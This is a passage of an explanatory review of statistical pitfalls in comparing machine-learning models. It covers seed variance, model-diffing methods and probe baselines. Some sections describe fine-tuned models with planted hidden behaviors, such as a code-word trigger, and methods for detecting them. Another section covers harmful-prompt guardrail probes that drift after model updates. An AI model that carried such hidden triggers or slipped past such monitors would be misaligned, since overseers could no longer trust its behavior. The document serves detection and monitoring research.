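variance of the difference = σ² + σ² = 2σ².

The standard deviation of the difference is therefore √2 × σ, or 1.41σ. If the recipes are equally good and the scores follow a bell curve, the difference stays within 1.96 of its standard deviations 95% of the time. The threshold for a recipe claim is

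1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ.

This assumes σ is known. Usually someone has to estimate it from a few extra runs, and the estimate may be too low by chance. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number, 2.776 for an estimate from five runs. The threshold becomes 2.776 × √2, or 3.93 estimated standard deviations.

| Runs used to estimate the spread | Threshold, in seed standard deviations |
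|---|---|
| Spread known exactly | 2.77 |
| 10 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 6.09 |

In the Greek experiment, the threshold would be 12.2 points if the standard deviation were known to be 4.4 points. Because the standard deviation is estimated from three runs, the threshold is 26.8 points, which is a larger gap than any plausible change to the training data would produce.

A real difference exactly at the threshold would also go undetected half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. More runs per recipe help with both problems. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a true 6.3-point difference 90% of the time would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and a 3.2-point difference about 40, both more than they had the resources to do.

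A bell curve may not fit these scores well. Two of the three runs scored about 76 and the other scored nearly 8 points lower, which looks more like an occasional failed run than ordinary scatter. If one run in three fails this way, there is a 44% chance that exactly one of two runs of the same recipe will fail, producing a false difference of about 8 points.

Sälevä and colleagues cite Bethard for the view that developers should tune the seed like any other setting, which is an argument for leaving seeds out of error bars. Tuning the seed makes sense for a developer choosing a model to release, but it makes recipe comparisons worse if the two sides try different numbers of seeds. By luck alone, the best of ten runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical run, which is nearly 7 points with the spread in the Greek experiment.

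### False claims of superiority in medical imaging

The 2.77σ threshold covers a comparison on fixed questions. A claim that one recipe is better on new cases must also allow for the choice of test cases. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) allowed for both training seeds and test cases in medical imaging, where models classify scans or outline organs and tumors. Without accounting for training seeds, Christodoulou and colleagues had already estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of outlining papers claimed a better method when the chance that the other method was truly better exceeded 5%.

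Sanchez and colleagues added them to the variance of the difference:

total variance = sampling variance + (seed variance of A) + (seed variance of B).

They set the seed standard deviation at 1 point, a middle value from studies that had retrained such models. For outlining tasks they used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. Putting their typical values into the formula gives these chances that the method with the higher score is in fact no better:

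| Lead | Test scans | Without seed variation | With seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100 | 3% | 8% |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 2% | 25% |

As with prompts, adding test cases doesn't reduce the variation due to seeds, so a 1-point lead would still have a 24% chance of being false with unlimited scans. In the simulations, a lead had to exceed about 3 points to be safe. It had to reach 4 points for outlining with fewer than 100 scans, and 6 points for classification with fewer than 300 cases.

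These figures may be too pessimistic. The retraining studies had test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less seed variation on larger test sets. Part of the measured spread is also sampling error, because two equally good copies make mistakes on different scans. The formula counts that part twice.

### Fifty-four tokenizers

Retraining every model several times is impractical when a study compares dozens of recipes. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) compared 54 tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) by training a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each. They retrained the models for only five of the tokenizers, with different initial weights, and pooled the results to estimate the spread between runs of the same recipe. For an outcome with one value per model, this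 took 12 runs and gave about as good an estimate as eight runs of one recipe would.

Their main outcome was bits per byte, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The pooled seed standard deviation was 0.0023 for a single language and 0.0012 for the average of 31 languages. For averages, they counted a gap between two models only if it was at least about twice the standard deviation of a difference, or 2.83 seed standard deviations. The t-based threshold for this many runs is 3.34, so theirs is slightly lenient.

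For single languages, the paper uses a much weaker standard, counting any gap above one seed standard deviation as "larger than seed variation". Two runs with the same tokenizer would differ by that much 48% of the time. The main finding doesn't depend on this rule. In all 31 languages, the spread across the 54 tokenizers was larger than the spread across seeds. For Chinese, the spread across tokenizers was 0.062, about 27 times the pooled seed value.

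Meister and colleagues also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each group of related tests, such as tests of which tokenizer properties correlate with better predictions. A study like this needs both the correction and a seed threshold. If all 54 tokenizers were equally good, a 5% seed threshold alone would produce about 70 false differences among their 1,431 pairs, and the correction doesn't account for seed noise if the p-values ignore it.

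A difference between two models can be larger than the variation between seeds and still depend on which questions were in the test. On a test of grammar, scores varied more between tokenizers than between seeds in 21 of 24 languages. But in 16 of the 24, the variation between seeds was smaller than the uncertainty from the limited number of test sentences.

### When retraining costs too much

Retraining a large model ten times to get an error bar takes too much compute to be practical, and even small models require a lot. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used 23,000 GPU hours to train 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders.

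Instead of training with several seeds, one proposal that takes less compute is to measure how much the score fluctuates between the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of a single run. Benchmarks with more of this fluctuation also had more seed variation. Across benchmarks, the fluctuation accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from initial weights and 86% of those in noise from data order. It is therefore a good way to identify noisy benchmarks, but it may not give the right σ for a threshold, since two quantities can rise and fall together without being equal. It could also miss a failed run, because the last checkpoints of a run that has settled at 68.7 may all score about 68.7.

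Another option is to use the spread measured on smaller models, which assumes that it doesn't change with model size. Checkpoint measurements by Heineman and colleagues suggest that it often does. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the fluctuation was 15.3% of the average score for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.4% for one with 32 billion. On MMLU, it was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6% and 1.2% for four models in order of increasing size. A figure taken from a smaller model could therefore be several times too high or too low, depending on the benchmark.

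Borrowing the seed spread of a similar recipe is also risky. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for two fine-tuning recipes on the same trivia questions. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points for the first recipe (three runs) and 1.6 for the second (four runs). Taken at face value, these imply thresholds of about 0.3 and 4.4 points, so someone who judged the second recipe by the first one's spread would accept many false differences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that they are assuming their Qwen figure applies to other model families. They suspect that mixture-of-experts models may be unusually sensitive to the seed, because it can affect which sub-networks get trained, but they had no ordinary model for comparison.

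The borrowed number also has to include the same sources of randomness. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), because of a coding oversight, the seed changed the initial weights but not the order of the training data across the three runs in each group. The paper therefore treats its reported spread as a lower bound. The tokenizer experiment and the ten models of Madaan and colleagues have the same limitation, but by design.

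Developers who fine-tune an existing model can often repeat just the fine-tuning, as in the Greek experiment. This measures the variation from fine-tuning but not from the original training. That is enough to compare two fine-tuning recipes that start from the same model.

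## Written descriptions of how two models differ

A comparison can detect a real change but describe it wrongly. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognizing prime numbers between March and June 2023. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 numbers, and the June version only 2.4%. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

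In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers as well. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that GPT-4's default guess had changed, but that the model had never been good at telling primes from composites.

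Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper gives the sum as 99.7%), which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March version's 84.0% may fit too. Always answering "prime" would score only 50%, but the model may have done little more than check the last digit. About two thirds of the composites in the sampled range, 1,000 to 20,000, are even or end in 5, so a program that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would also score about 84%.

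Chen and colleagues also found that the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638. In a presentation that October, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

### From paired answers to a hypothesis

People wrote the descriptions of GPT-4, but language models can now write such descriptions too. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two automated methods. Both need only the models' answers, so they also work on models whose weights are secret. For each pair of models, the team collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

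The first method uses a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at most steps:

1. Gemini reads each prompt with both answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups similar differences into clusters.
3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "gives short answers".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the cluster's differences named. If fewer than 65% of them named the same model, it drops the cluster.
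5. Gemini checks each remaining hypothesis against the same 1,000 pairs of answers, and the program drops those that don't hold up.

The rival method, which the team adapted from Jiang and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the answers, and the autoencoder breaks its activations into latents. The method counts how many answers from each of the two compared models activate each latent, and keeps the latents whose counts differ most. Gemini then labels these latents from example texts and condenses the labels into 40 hypotheses. The hypotheses depend on which latents the autoencoder learned, and retraining it would produce a somewhat different set of latents.

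### Testing hypotheses on new prompts

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts. They gave Gemini, the judge, a hypothesis, a prompt and the two models' answers in random order, but withheld which model the hypothesis named. Gemini picked the answer that showed the hypothesized behavior more strongly, or neither.

The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of prompts for which the judge picked an answer. Its *accuracy* is the share of those picks that went to the model the hypothesis named. Earlier work used a score that combines the two:

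difference score = (right picks − wrong picks) / (number of prompts) = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

Two very different hypotheses can get the same score, as in this example with 500 prompts:

| | Right picks | Wrong picks | Frequency | Accuracy | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare behavior, always the named model | 50 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Constant behavior, barely more in the named model | 275 | 225 | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |

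If the judge picked at random, a 50–0 split would essentially never happen. A split at least as lopsided as 275–225 would happen about 3% of the time, so someone who tested 40 hypotheses should expect about one such split by chance.

The combined score can also rank an important finding low. In one of the team's comparisons, the hypothesis that a model gave unethical or dangerous advice scored only 0.03, because it had 100% accuracy but 3.4% frequency. The hypothesis that the same model often made up facts scored 0.17, with 71.3% accuracy and 39.1% frequency.

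### Results for three pairs of models

In two of the pairs, one model was a fine-tuned version of the other with a planted behavior. The third pair was two releases of a Google model.

| Pair | Planted behavior | Average accuracy, language-model method | Average accuracy, autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Both methods found it | above 87% | above 87% |
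| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume the user is female | Neither method found it | above 87% | above 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview releases | None | 63.4% | 72.3% |

For Qwen, only the language-model method reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter. They averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model. For Gemini, both methods found that the preview release used more tables. The language-model method described this as presenting "organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method identified the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw tables.

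The Gemma result shows that a list of accurate hypotheses can omit the difference that matters. Both methods correctly reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, but neither reported that it assumed a female user. The model did this when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but few of the WildChat prompts were like that. Kempf and colleagues picked the 57 most suitable of the 1,000 prompts and sampled 200 answers to each from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models.

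Even the result of this follow-up depended on which model judged the answers. Two versions of Gemini disagreed about which of the two compared models made the assumption more often on English prompts. One version also gave opposite verdicts on two answers that both advised modest dress "especially for women".

### How false descriptions get through

Suppose two models behave identically, and Gemini attributes each difference it lists to one or the other at random. A cluster of 10 differences would pass the 65% rule about 34% of the time, a cluster of 20 about 26%, and a cluster of 100 about 0.4%. The rule is therefore fairly safe only for large clusters.

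The check in step 5 does little to remove these errors, because it uses the same answers that produced the hypotheses. If model A happened to use more tables in those 1,000 answers, the judge will find the same tables again. Kempf and colleagues treat this step only as a check on consistency. The 500 new prompts are a much better test, since the hypotheses were already fixed. But the error bars cover the average over all hypotheses, and the team reports no test of whether each one beats 50%. The average for the Gemini pair was 63.4%, so some of its hypotheses could be no better than chance.

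The judge may also report a behavior because its instructions tell it to look for one. It can answer "neither" for a close case only after trying four tie-breakers, which probably inflates the frequencies. The hypothesis that the preview release used clear formatting and headings had a frequency of 87.4% but an accuracy of 70.0%. Reporting behaviors too readily can't produce high accuracy by itself, because the judge isn't told which model the hypothesis names.

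The judge can pick the right model for the wrong reason. One hypothesis from the autoencoder method was that the fine-tuned Qwen used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. The judge reached 91.1% accuracy with this hypothesis, but it could have done so by looking only for harmful advice. The part about connecting words may well be false, since the fine-tuned model's answers were about a seventh as long as the original's.

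A word count would answer that question. Simple counts confirmed some of the other descriptions. The share of Gemini answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between the two releases, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

A hypothesis can also be wrong because the model writing it relies on a misleading clue. In *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent receives a list of tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and it can also question the original and fine-tuned models. If the two sources of evidence conflict, it is told to prefer the hypothesis most consistent with the list. But when the fine-tuning data included ordinary web text as well as planted false facts, the method often picked up pornographic terms unrelated to those facts. Kocher and colleagues also ran the agent without the list, which tests whether the list helps but doesn't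 show what the agent would report if the two models were the same.

### Null comparisons for written descriptions

To count a method's false descriptions, researchers could sample two batches of answers from one model, label them A and B, and run every step of the method on them. As in Li and Ni's self-comparison, any difference left at the end would be false, and accuracy on new prompts should be close to 50%.

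Another option is to shuffle the names of two different models, as Li and Ni also did. This would take little extra computation for the language-model method, because the clusters in step 2 ignore the names. Researchers could reuse the clusters and the judge's existing picks, swap the names for about half the prompts, and reapply the 65% rule. Only the clusters that the original run dropped would need new judging. Recording the highest accuracy in each of 1,000 shuffles would give a threshold that accounts for the number of hypotheses, much as max-t does for benchmark gaps.

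Kempf and colleagues report neither kind of null comparison, and Kocher and colleagues report no run on identical models. Their published accuracies therefore come without a measured false-alarm rate.

These two controls also can't show what caused a difference. To find out whether the risky content of the financial advice made Qwen's answers shorter, researchers would need another copy fine-tuned in the same way on sound advice of similar length. If that copy's answers were equally short, the risky content would not be the cause.

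### Models that describe their own training

Researchers can also ask a fine-tuned model how its behavior is unusual. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a planted behavior, such as switching to French when the prompt contained a code word. The eighth was a control trained on ordinary data.

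Models often fail to report such behaviors by default, so the study compared two kinds of LoRA adapter that get a model to report them. The existing method, Introspection Adapters, trains one adapter on many models with known behaviors, then attaches it to new models. The new method, SAR, trains a separate adapter for each model. It first measures how the model's activations on its fine-tuning data differ from those on neutral prompts, then trains the adapter to push activations in the direction of that difference while the model answers questions about itself.

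Each method produced 500 reports per model, five for each of 100 questions. A language model judged whether each report matched the planted behavior, and a second judging step sorted nearly all the reports that didn't match into five categories:

- an invented behavior, meaning a distinctive claim unrelated to the planted one
- a claim that named part of the planted behavior
- an ordinary claim that any chatbot might make, such as having a knowledge cutoff
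- a response that performed the behavior instead of describing it
- incoherent text

Of all reports from Introspection Adapters, 59% described invented behaviors, compared with 29% of those from SAR. For two of the eight models, the share from Introspection Adapters was at least 99%.

Four people (Kutsyk and three volunteers) and two AI models then relabeled a sample of the reports that didn't match. Kutsyk and Zieliński used their labels to correct the rates:

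| Labels from | Introspection Adapters | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| All six raters | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| AI raters only | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Volunteers only | 0.51 | 0.40 |

SAR produces fewer invented behaviors in every row, but with the corrected labels the reduction is between a fifth and two fifths, not a half. The true rates may be higher for both methods, because the correction assumes that the judge was right about which reports matched. In a separate sample, a majority of the human raters agreed with only 64% of the matches.

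The judge was especially lenient with vague text. In a side experiment, a third method produced long reviews of the answers from the model that switched to French. The judge counted a match for 44 of the 100 questions, but none of the matching texts contained the word "French" or "France". One contained only the claim that the model behaved differently for different topics. Requiring one of those words lowered SAR's count only from 90 to 85.

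A report can also count as a match even if it is partly invented, because the judge checked only the behavior, not its trigger. Reports from both methods often described the behavior correctly but made up the trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish.

The control model matters because SAR trains its adapter to continue openings that presuppose a quirk, such as "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I". The control's training data had mostly reinforced thorough answers, so the study counted a claim of unusual thoroughness as correct. At least one of five reports included this claim for 72 of the 100 questions with SAR, 55 with no adapter and 36 with Introspection Adapters. The other reports with Introspection Adapters mostly described invented quirks.

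This is still not a null comparison, because the control had been fine-tuned and there was a correct answer to find. A stricter test would apply SAR to the original Qwen3-14B, with a random set of ordinary prompts in place of the fine-tuning data. Any newly learned behavior SAR reported would then be false.

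## Probes that find a concept in an untrained network

Researchers who compare two models' internals rather than their answers often start with probes. A probe can detect a concept even in a network with random weights.

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes the dead salmon scan mentioned earlier. In the scan, 16 of 8,064 small volumes appeared to respond to the photographs, each at p < 0.001, but none did after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

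*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a network with BERT's design but random weights. The team ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and, at each layer, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. They then used two methods to look for sentiment, meaning whether the review was positive or negative.

The first was to split each layer's averages into principal components, the directions along which the sentences differ most, and correlate each component with sentiment. Some combinations of layer and component had p-values below 0.05, but this repeats the salmon error. If there were 12 layers with 50 components each, chance alone would produce about 30 such correlations. The correlations the team found are individually weak, and the team does not expect them to remain significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg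 correction.

Probes trained on each layer of the untrained network predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this problem, because a probe can beat chance here without any luck. The text contains information about sentiment, and the random layers preserve it because they consistently turn different words into different activations. A probe can therefore learn that the activations produced by "awful" usually come from negative reviews.

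### What a probe's accuracy depends on

To train a linear probe, the most common kind, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run labeled texts through the model and record the activations at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. Find one weight per activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones.
3. Compute this sum for texts that played no part in step 2, and count how often it gives the right label.

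A probe's result depends partly on the model, but much of it can come from the texts. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to use a probe to separate texts a model had seen during training from texts it had not. On WikiMIA, a test set for this problem, a classifier reached about 86% accuracy without using anything the model had computed. The "seen" texts are older than the "unseen" ones, so they differ in topic and vocabulary.

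The width of the model, meaning the number of activations per layer, also matters. Suppose models A and B separate positive from negative reviews equally well, but A has 768 activations per layer and B has 4,096. B's probe has to estimate more weights from the same number of texts, so it makes larger errors. For a very simple probe, which uses the direction from the average negative review to the average positive one,

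accuracy ≈ Φ( s² / √(s² + d/n) ).

Here d is the width, n is the number of training texts, and s is half the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The formula assumes independent noise of equal size in every activation.

With s = 1 and unlimited training texts, both probes would reach 84%. With 1,000 texts, A's probe would reach 77% and B's 67%. Someone who concluded that A represents sentiment better would be reporting a false difference of 10 points. With 100,000 texts, the gap would be less than half a point. Real activations are correlated, and a wider model may preserve more of the text, so in practice the bias could favor either model.

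Braun measured the effect of width in a simulation. The method compared a probe on the model's activations with a second probe on surface features of the text. If the first probe did better by a large enough margin, that counted as a sign that the model had seen the texts. None of the simulated models had seen them. Braun then changed only the number of surface features.

| Surface features | Accuracy of the second probe | Clean models flagged |
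|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

The test was supposed to flag 5% of clean models. With 1,200 features it flagged nearly all of them, because the second probe had become less accurate.

The scale of the activations can cause a similar problem. Researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If B's activations are ten times smaller than A's, B's probe needs weights ten times larger to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty 100 times larger. Rescaling every activation to a standard deviation of 1, as Braun does, removes this difference.

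### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these assignments only by memorizing them. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

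| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the large one can also memorize random labels almost as accurately. Its accuracy on real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

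Hewitt and Liang also compared two layers of ELMo using a linear probe. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which helps with both tasks. Similarly, one model could have slightly higher probe accuracy than another because a probe can identify words more easily from its activations.

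Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe got 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. This was the worst selectivity of any probe in the study, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on the control task also depends on the model, since some activations make words easier to identify. A difference in selectivity between two models might therefore reflect only how easily words can be identified from their activations.

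A control task is more useful when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so a probe can still use that shortcut. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, so they must detect more than position.

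### The test against random networks

The comparison with random networks that *The Dead Salmons* recommends has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Make B networks of the same design with random weights.
3. Train a new probe on each of them in exactly the same way.
4. Count how many of these probes are at least as accurate as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

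If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, p is 4/101, or 0.040. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false positive rate at or below the intended level, even with few random networks. The smallest possible p is therefore 0.0099 with 100 networks and 0.048 with 20.

The team applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, they used 1,000 IMDb sentences and the trained BERT. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, as its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

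For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers remained significantly better, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with always guessing the most common label. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start of the network) and is still present after the random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For the random networks, the team kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of the variation that the probe predicts) of about 0.45, which was about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38. By the final layers, the trained model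 was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what was in its embeddings, but the comparison with guessing greatly exaggerated how much its layers had added.

To compare two models of different designs, each needs its own random networks. Here is a made-up example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy after training | 82% | 85% |
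| Same design, random weights | 70% | 76% |
| Difference | 12 points | 9 points |

B has the more accurate probe, but training raised probe accuracy more for A. The claim that B's training taught it more about the concept would be false by this measure. The measure is only rough, because accuracy is harder to raise when it is already high. With a single training run per model, the 3-point gap in gains could also come from the training seed.

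Two models also don't necessarily differ just because one passes the test and the other doesn't. If 3 of 100 random networks match the first model and 6 match the second, the p-values are 0.040 and 0.069, so only the first model passes even though the results are almost the same.

### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline rules out a different explanation for a probe's success.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
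|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe fits noise |
| Random weights throughout | Any network of this design would give the same result |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | The concept was already in the word embeddings |
| Networks trained on another task | Any training would give the same result |

*The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This can test a claim about single neurons, but it doesn't work for an ordinary linear probe, whose accuracy stays the same after a rotation.

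Shuffling labels takes the least work of the options, but it can produce a test that is far too easy to pass. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics. Each network takes a position and a time, and outputs the solution at that point. The concepts were quantities such as the solution's steepness. Compared with a control that shuffled a concept's values among the points, every concept passed by more than 5 standard deviations. Both the real concepts and the activations vary smoothly from point to point, while shuffled values jump around and no probe can predict them. The same could happen in a language model if someone shuffled token labels for a concept that rarely changes within a document, such as its topic.

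Patil and colleagues therefore compared each network with 20 baseline networks, 5 untrained and 15 trained on other equations. They counted a concept only if its probe scored above the 95th percentile of the baselines. Of 25 concepts, 16 passed, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Most concepts failed for the heat equation, although the trained network had solved it with an error of 0.1%. Its solution is a smooth bump, and probes on every network had an R² of about 1. The test worked better for sharper features. In a follow-up on the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid, the probe for one term of the equation had an R² of 0.99, while the 95th percentile of the baselines was 0.15.

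But beating this baseline doesn't show that a network has learned its task. One network had an error of 98% on its equation, and three of its four concepts still beat the baseline.

A baseline is also an estimate and has its own error. Braun's improved method trains probes at every layer to separate two groups of texts that the model has never seen, and subtracts the results from those for the texts of interest. It then computes a p-value by shuffling labels while keeping this baseline fixed, but the baseline depends on how Braun split the unseen texts. Across eight random splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results.

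This changed the study's only significant result. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model on some of a benchmark's questions, repeating each one 7 times, and Braun's test detected this with p = 0.0075. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled results. Adding the two variances makes the total standard deviation √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65 times what the test had assumed. This puts the result 1.47 standard deviations above zero instead of 2.43, which gives p ≈ 0.07. Braun's own calculation gave 0.0745. We already had reason to doubt the result, because the test found nothing significant in a model that had seen the same questions 50 times.

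### Old probes on updated models

Some developers use probes to flag harmful prompts. If they replace the model but keep the old probe, a change in the number of flagged prompts can look like a change in behavior.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They tested two of the updates with a second set of prompts, making 18 comparisons in total.

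If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false alarm rate at threshold T is

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ).

Suppose μ = 0 and σ = 1 before the update. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. Raising the mean to 0.5 would increase this rate to 3.4%, raising the standard deviation to 1.2 would increase it to 2.6%, and doing both would increase it to 6.4%. The probe may still separate harmful from harmless prompts just as well, because the scores of harmful prompts can move in the same way.

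A common measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay almost the same while the false alarm rate rises. When Shire and Kim moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the rate roughly tripled and AUROC changed by 0.0002.

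The rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. It fell by at least half in one, between two versions of Mistral's chat model, where the probe's detection of harmful prompts dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The rate changed this much in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group, which mostly went from a base model to a chat model, and in three of the nine in the second, which mostly updated existing chat models. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

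On 250 safe prompts that sound harmful, the share that the old probe flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0% in one layer of Mistral-7B. This result shows only that the activations moved relative to a fixed threshold. The probe doesn't measure refusals, so the increase doesn't show that the new model refuses safe requests more often.

The movement may still reflect something about training. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three datasets, the two safety datasets changed the false alarm rate 5 to 7 times as much as the general one. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe labels harmful, but they haven't shown that this is the cause, and they trained with only one seed.

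To find out how much of the change in the false alarm rate came from the scores' mean and spread, they shifted and rescaled the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. In a test they had planned in advance, this reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. Many of the 63 were easy because the rate had barely changed. In the 22 cases where it had changed more, the method succeeded in 17, and shifting the mean alone succeeded in 9.

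Shire and Kim also ran one model on two types of graphics card, which works as a null comparison. The activations were identical in only 1 of 17 layers, but the false alarm rate changed by at most 0.3%. Hardware differences therefore can't explain the large changes, at least for that model.

Their proposed check needs only a stored set of harmless prompts. The developer runs them through the new model, puts the mean and standard deviation of their scores into the formula above, and investigates if the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved. Shire and Kim compared this with other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer:

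| Check | Large changes caught | Other cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any shift in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count does about as well as the estimate and is simpler. Neither is perfect, partly because a 1% rate on 1,000 prompts gives only about 10 alarms, and chance typically changes that number by about 3.

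Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in the nine comparisons of the first group. It also corrected a false difference in detection after the Mistral-7B update. With the old threshold, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught appeared to rise from 39.6% to 79.1%, but with the new threshold it fell slightly, to 35.1%.

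## The same sparse dictionary trained twice

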